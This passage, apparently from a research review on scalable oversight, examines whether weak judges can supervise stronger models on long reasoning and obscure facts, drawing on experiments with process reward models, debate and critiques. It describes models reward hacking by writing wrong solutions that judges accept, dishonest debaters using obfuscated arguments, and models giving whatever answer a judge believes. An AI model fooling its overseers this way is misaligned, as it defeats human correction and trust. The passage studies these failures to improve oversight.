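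To test whether this was a cause, they prepared copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B in several ways before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained each copy on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either detailed reasoning or only the final solutions.

The detailed reasoning made the model's later answers more faithful and let it learn from just eight problems or from its own most common answers. Extra mathematical text increased these gains. With 70% of the labels wrong, reasoning examples alone didn't help much, but combining them with the extra text did. Extra text followed by solutions without reasoning also helped modestly in that case, so examples of reasoning may not always be essential.

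However, the repair relied on good supervision. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the model saw tens of thousands of correctly solved problems before the weak supervision began. A supervisor who can check only easy problems could supply some of these, but the experiment didn't test whether easy problems alone would be enough.

### What wrong labels mean for each kind of difficulty

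For long chains of reasoning, whether the supervisor writes full solutions or only final answers matters as much as how often they are right. A full solution with a wrong result can still teach useful steps, but a wrong final answer can cause a good solution to be penalised. The supervisor's typical mistakes are also likely to be active labels, because a model can make the same mistakes. For example, a model that sometimes forgets to carry a digit can produce the same wrong product.

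A wrong label for an obscure fact has no correct steps in it. If a supervisor guesses a random name for the winner of the award that Michio Sugeno won, the model will probably never produce that name, so reinforcement learning won't teach it the error, but the question will be wasted. If the supervisor names someone more famous whom the model also tends to guess, reinforcement learning will reward the error. Training the model to imitate the labels is riskier, because a wrong name has the same effect on the model as a fact it never learned, and learning many such facts made Gekhman and colleagues' model worse at recalling others.

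None of these experiments compared equally inaccurate labels for rare facts and for long chains of reasoning. Most used mathematics, where Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining matters for reasoning as well as for facts. If so, a model can overcome a supervisor's mistakes on long problems when it has already learned much of the reasoning they require, just as it can on obscure facts when it has stored the answer.

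## Can a weak judge check long solutions and obscure facts?

A supervisor who can't solve a problem may still be able to tell whether a solution is right. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer only takes multiplying 89 by 97. When a weak judge supervises a stronger model, the model supplies the answers and the judge only has to accept or reject them.

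### Why steps are easier to check than facts

Written steps split a long chain of reasoning into short pieces that can be checked separately. Someone working out John's driving bill has to do the steps in order, but someone checking a written solution already has the intermediate numbers. They can check that 60 × $2 = $120 and that $120 × 250 = $30,000 in either order, or give one check to a colleague. Checking takes about as much work as solving, but almost none of it has to wait for another result.

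Someone also has to check that the steps together answer the question. If a solution leaves out the return trip, its total can be wrong even though every multiplication is correct.

A bare fact has no reasoning steps for the judge to check separately, because it can't be derived from common knowledge. If a model answers that Michio Sugeno won an award in 2010, the judge can ask for reasons, and the model can reply that he worked in the right field. The judge would have to look that up too, and even if it is true, someone else may have won.

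In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from data. They say that debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, mainly checks the first kind. After years of experience, an expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

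Checking a fact may be no easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test on Natural Questions in which Qwen-2 models were no better at checking answers than at giving them. In the paper's own experiments with made-up facts, models were better at checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. One plausible reason is that a model that has never seen a fact can neither produce nor recognize it, while a model that has seen it many times can do both.

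### Information that a supervisor can't reach

A supervisor can learn a fact by checking it themselves, or by training a model on facts they can check and relying on it to report other facts truthfully too. AI safety researchers call information inaccessible if neither method works. Anyone with a search engine can check Sugeno's award, but what a person was thinking when they made a decision may be inaccessible, even if a model represents it internally to predict what they will do next.

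Labels on easy questions can't rule out a model that has learned to give popular answers instead of true ones, or one that gives whatever answer the judge is most likely to believe. On questions the judge can't check, the second kind of model earns at least as much reward as an honest one, and more when the truth sounds implausible. Requiring consistent answers doesn't help if the model can make its false answers agree with each other. Barnes and Christiano expect most ways of rewarding a model to favour plausible answers over honest ones when nobody knows the right answer.

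For a long calculation, a judge who checks every step can tell the two models apart. A false total needs a false step somewhere.

### Training a checker on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether the ability to check solutions carries over from easy to hard problems better than the ability to write solutions. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. The supervisor could provide solutions and answers for the easy problems (levels 1–3), but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5).

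They first fine-tuned Llemma, an open mathematics model, to write solutions. The table shows the 34-billion-parameter version's accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels.

| Author of the training solutions | Answer scored | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on all levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | First answer | 32.2% | 35.4% |
| ChatGPT | Most common of 256 | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 24.8% | 25.6% |
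| GPT-4 | Most common of 256 | 46.0% | 46.4% |

Leaving out the hard problems lowered scores by at most 3.2 points. The gap was smaller with solutions from a version of GPT-4 without instruction training. Sun and colleagues suspect that Llemma learned little more than a format from these lower-quality solutions.

Next, they trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution for correctness, on easy problems only. Llemma wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model scored the steps. They multiplied the step scores to get a score for each solution, then added up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions reach 15 with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two reach 25 with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. An ordinary vote picks 15 by three to two, but adding up the scores picks 25 by 1.3 to 0.4.

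Weighted votes consistently beat ordinary ones, and by a larger margin on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter Llemma reached 52.5%. Even a 7-billion-parameter checker improved the choice among that model's solutions, so a weak judge trained only on easy problems could help a stronger model with hard ones.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy mainly on easy problems. Sun and colleagues used a checker trained on easy problems to reward the smaller Llemma on problems of every level. Its overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of the best earlier model trained on all levels. Accuracy on easy problems rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is three more problems out of 262. With another training method, DPO, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.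 The checkers were therefore much more useful for choosing among solutions than for training a model to write better ones.

In programming, a checker trained on easy problems also helped with harder ones, though it judged complete programs instead of steps. Sun and colleagues trained both a solver and a checker on introductory problems. When the checker picked one of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. A solver trained on all levels solved 5.0% with a single attempt.

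Because the levels in MATH mix both kinds of difficulty, these experiments can't show which kind the checkers coped with.

Later work was less encouraging. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that none of three checkers beat an ordinary majority vote over eight solutions. Each checker picked a single solution, a method that Sun and colleagues had found worse than weighted voting. *ProcessBench* (2024) found that process reward models were usually worse at locating mistakes than general language models prompted to criticize a solution, and had more trouble with harder problems.

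### One error in a long argument

A judge can be right about nearly every step of a solution and still catch no errors. For example, if one step in a hundred is wrong, a judge that accepts every step is right 99% of the time.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on olympiad-level proofs, found that most checkers were lenient in this way. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 considered only odd values of a variable that could also be even. Both proofs omitted cases, which is harder to spot than a wrong sum. A fairly strong open model accepted both steps, while human annotators rejected them.

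Finding the first error in a solution is harder than judging single steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on artificial chains of 7–10 steps. The best one, Gemini 3.1, judged 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the chains. The paper concludes that finding the first error is a separate skill, but mistakes on single steps could explain the gap. A judge with an independent 94.1% chance of being right about each step would judge all of the first three steps correctly 83% of the time.

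*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that tries to justify every step in detail and reconsiders each apparent error before rejecting a proof. On 21 research-level proofs graded by experts, the agent found subtle errors missed by judges that assessed each proof as a whole, and it verified all but three of the valid proofs. These results are promising, but the sample is small.

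In theory, debate could spare the judge from checking every step. Suppose a model adds 1,024 numbers and writes down the running total after each one, and a critic disputes the final total. The judge asks the critic whether the total at the halfway point is right. If the critic says yes, the dispute moves to the second half. If not, it moves to the first half. After ten rounds, the judge has only a single addition to check.

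The original theory of debate showed that an efficient judge could use debate to supervise problems in PSPACE, a class that includes problems with far too many steps for anyone to carry out. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to exponentially long arguments, provided a person can understand each step. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

A real critic may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test can show is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

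Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, but they encountered the same problem when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater would choose a series of sensible-sounding claims, each about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer was wrong. With enough claims, some were false, but neither debater knew which.

Honest arguments looked similar. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. A judge who can check every claim doesn't need debate. When the judge can't check them all, Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate works only if the argument is short enough to search or if a few errors wouldn't overturn its conclusion.

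### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack a skill

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge answering alone. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, acted as judges. The accuracy figures appear only in charts, but the written results give the direction of each difference:

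| Type of task | What a weaker judge lacked | Debate compared with the judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about an article | The article | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Questions without an article | Knowledge or reasoning skill | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Questions with images | Nothing, as the only judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear difference |

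Debate therefore helped most when the judge lacked a text, but letting the judge read the article worked better still. The gain for GPT-3.5 on questions without an article is weak evidence (p = 0.037), because among several tests, one can easily reach that level by chance.

The questions without an article cover general knowledge (MMLU and TruthfulQA), mathematics and logic (GSM8K and PrOntoQA), and graduate-level science, which needs both obscure facts and long reasoning, so they don't separate the two difficulties. An analysis of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong is more informative. On logic questions, 11 of 12 failures came from the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, 6 of 12 failures involved ambiguous questions, and only one came from a logical error.

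A judge can be told exactly which step is wrong and still not recognize the error, so splitting an argument into steps helps only if the judge can check each step.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that predicts when debate works. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. For comparison, the judge also heard proposers without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. Both mainly require multi-step reasoning and involve hardly any obscure facts.

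The table reports gains in macro-F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges with correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing what they had heard.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checking without critic | Checking with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
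| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3–14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The sample is also small, with only five pairings.

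In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. One critique was enough, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so stopping after the first would save computation. This suggests that debate helps on these tasks by pointing to a specific flaw, such as an input on which a program fails.

Judging individual answers more accurately doesn't guarantee good training, because a model can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read either the solution alone or the solution with a short critique, which the model being trained also learned to write.

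| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reading solution and critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the answer | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself, so the model went well beyond its supervisor. The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. (This is not the measure Burns and colleagues used, which starts from the supervisor's own accuracy.)

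The difference grew with further training. Without critiques, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early tests without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

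### Debates about obscure claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a better test of knowledge difficulty. Its claims concern ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement, with no hidden article to quote from. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate:

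| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing both sides seems to matter.

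The title overstates the contrast between people and models. People's accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, they were still wrong 42% of the time. The stronger AI judges already judged most of the claims correctly before the debate, so the claims were hardly obscure for them. Gemma's result is worrying because it started with a fair number of correct answers and the debate led it to change many of them to wrong ones.

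*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level exam questions, which can require specialist knowledge, long reasoning or both. The results cover cases where two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. With ordinary debate, weak judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

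However, the judge here is trusting the models more than checking them. Once the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mostly on the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and a judge who can't check an obscure fact can't test that assumption.

### What quotations and sources change

A quotation turns a question about an obscure fact into a short reading task. If a model quotes the list of award winners, the judge can find Sugeno's name beside 2010 without already knowing who won that year. Kenton and colleagues, who used a program to verify quotations in their article tasks, point to an earlier experiment in which judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In that experiment, most of the help came from the quotations, and the arguments may have hindered the judges.

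The program compared only strings of text, so it couldn't check whether the article was true or whether a debater had left out the next sentence. An opponent can quote that sentence, which is a good reason to have two debaters even for simple facts. But if both rely on the same mistaken source, the judge will accept the mistake even though the quotation was verified.

When no source is available, more argument doesn't help much. In one of the TruthfulQA debates that Kenton and colleagues examined, the judge couldn't have settled the question without outside information. A search engine might have been enough. If the answer were in an unscanned letter, someone would have to go to the archive and read it.
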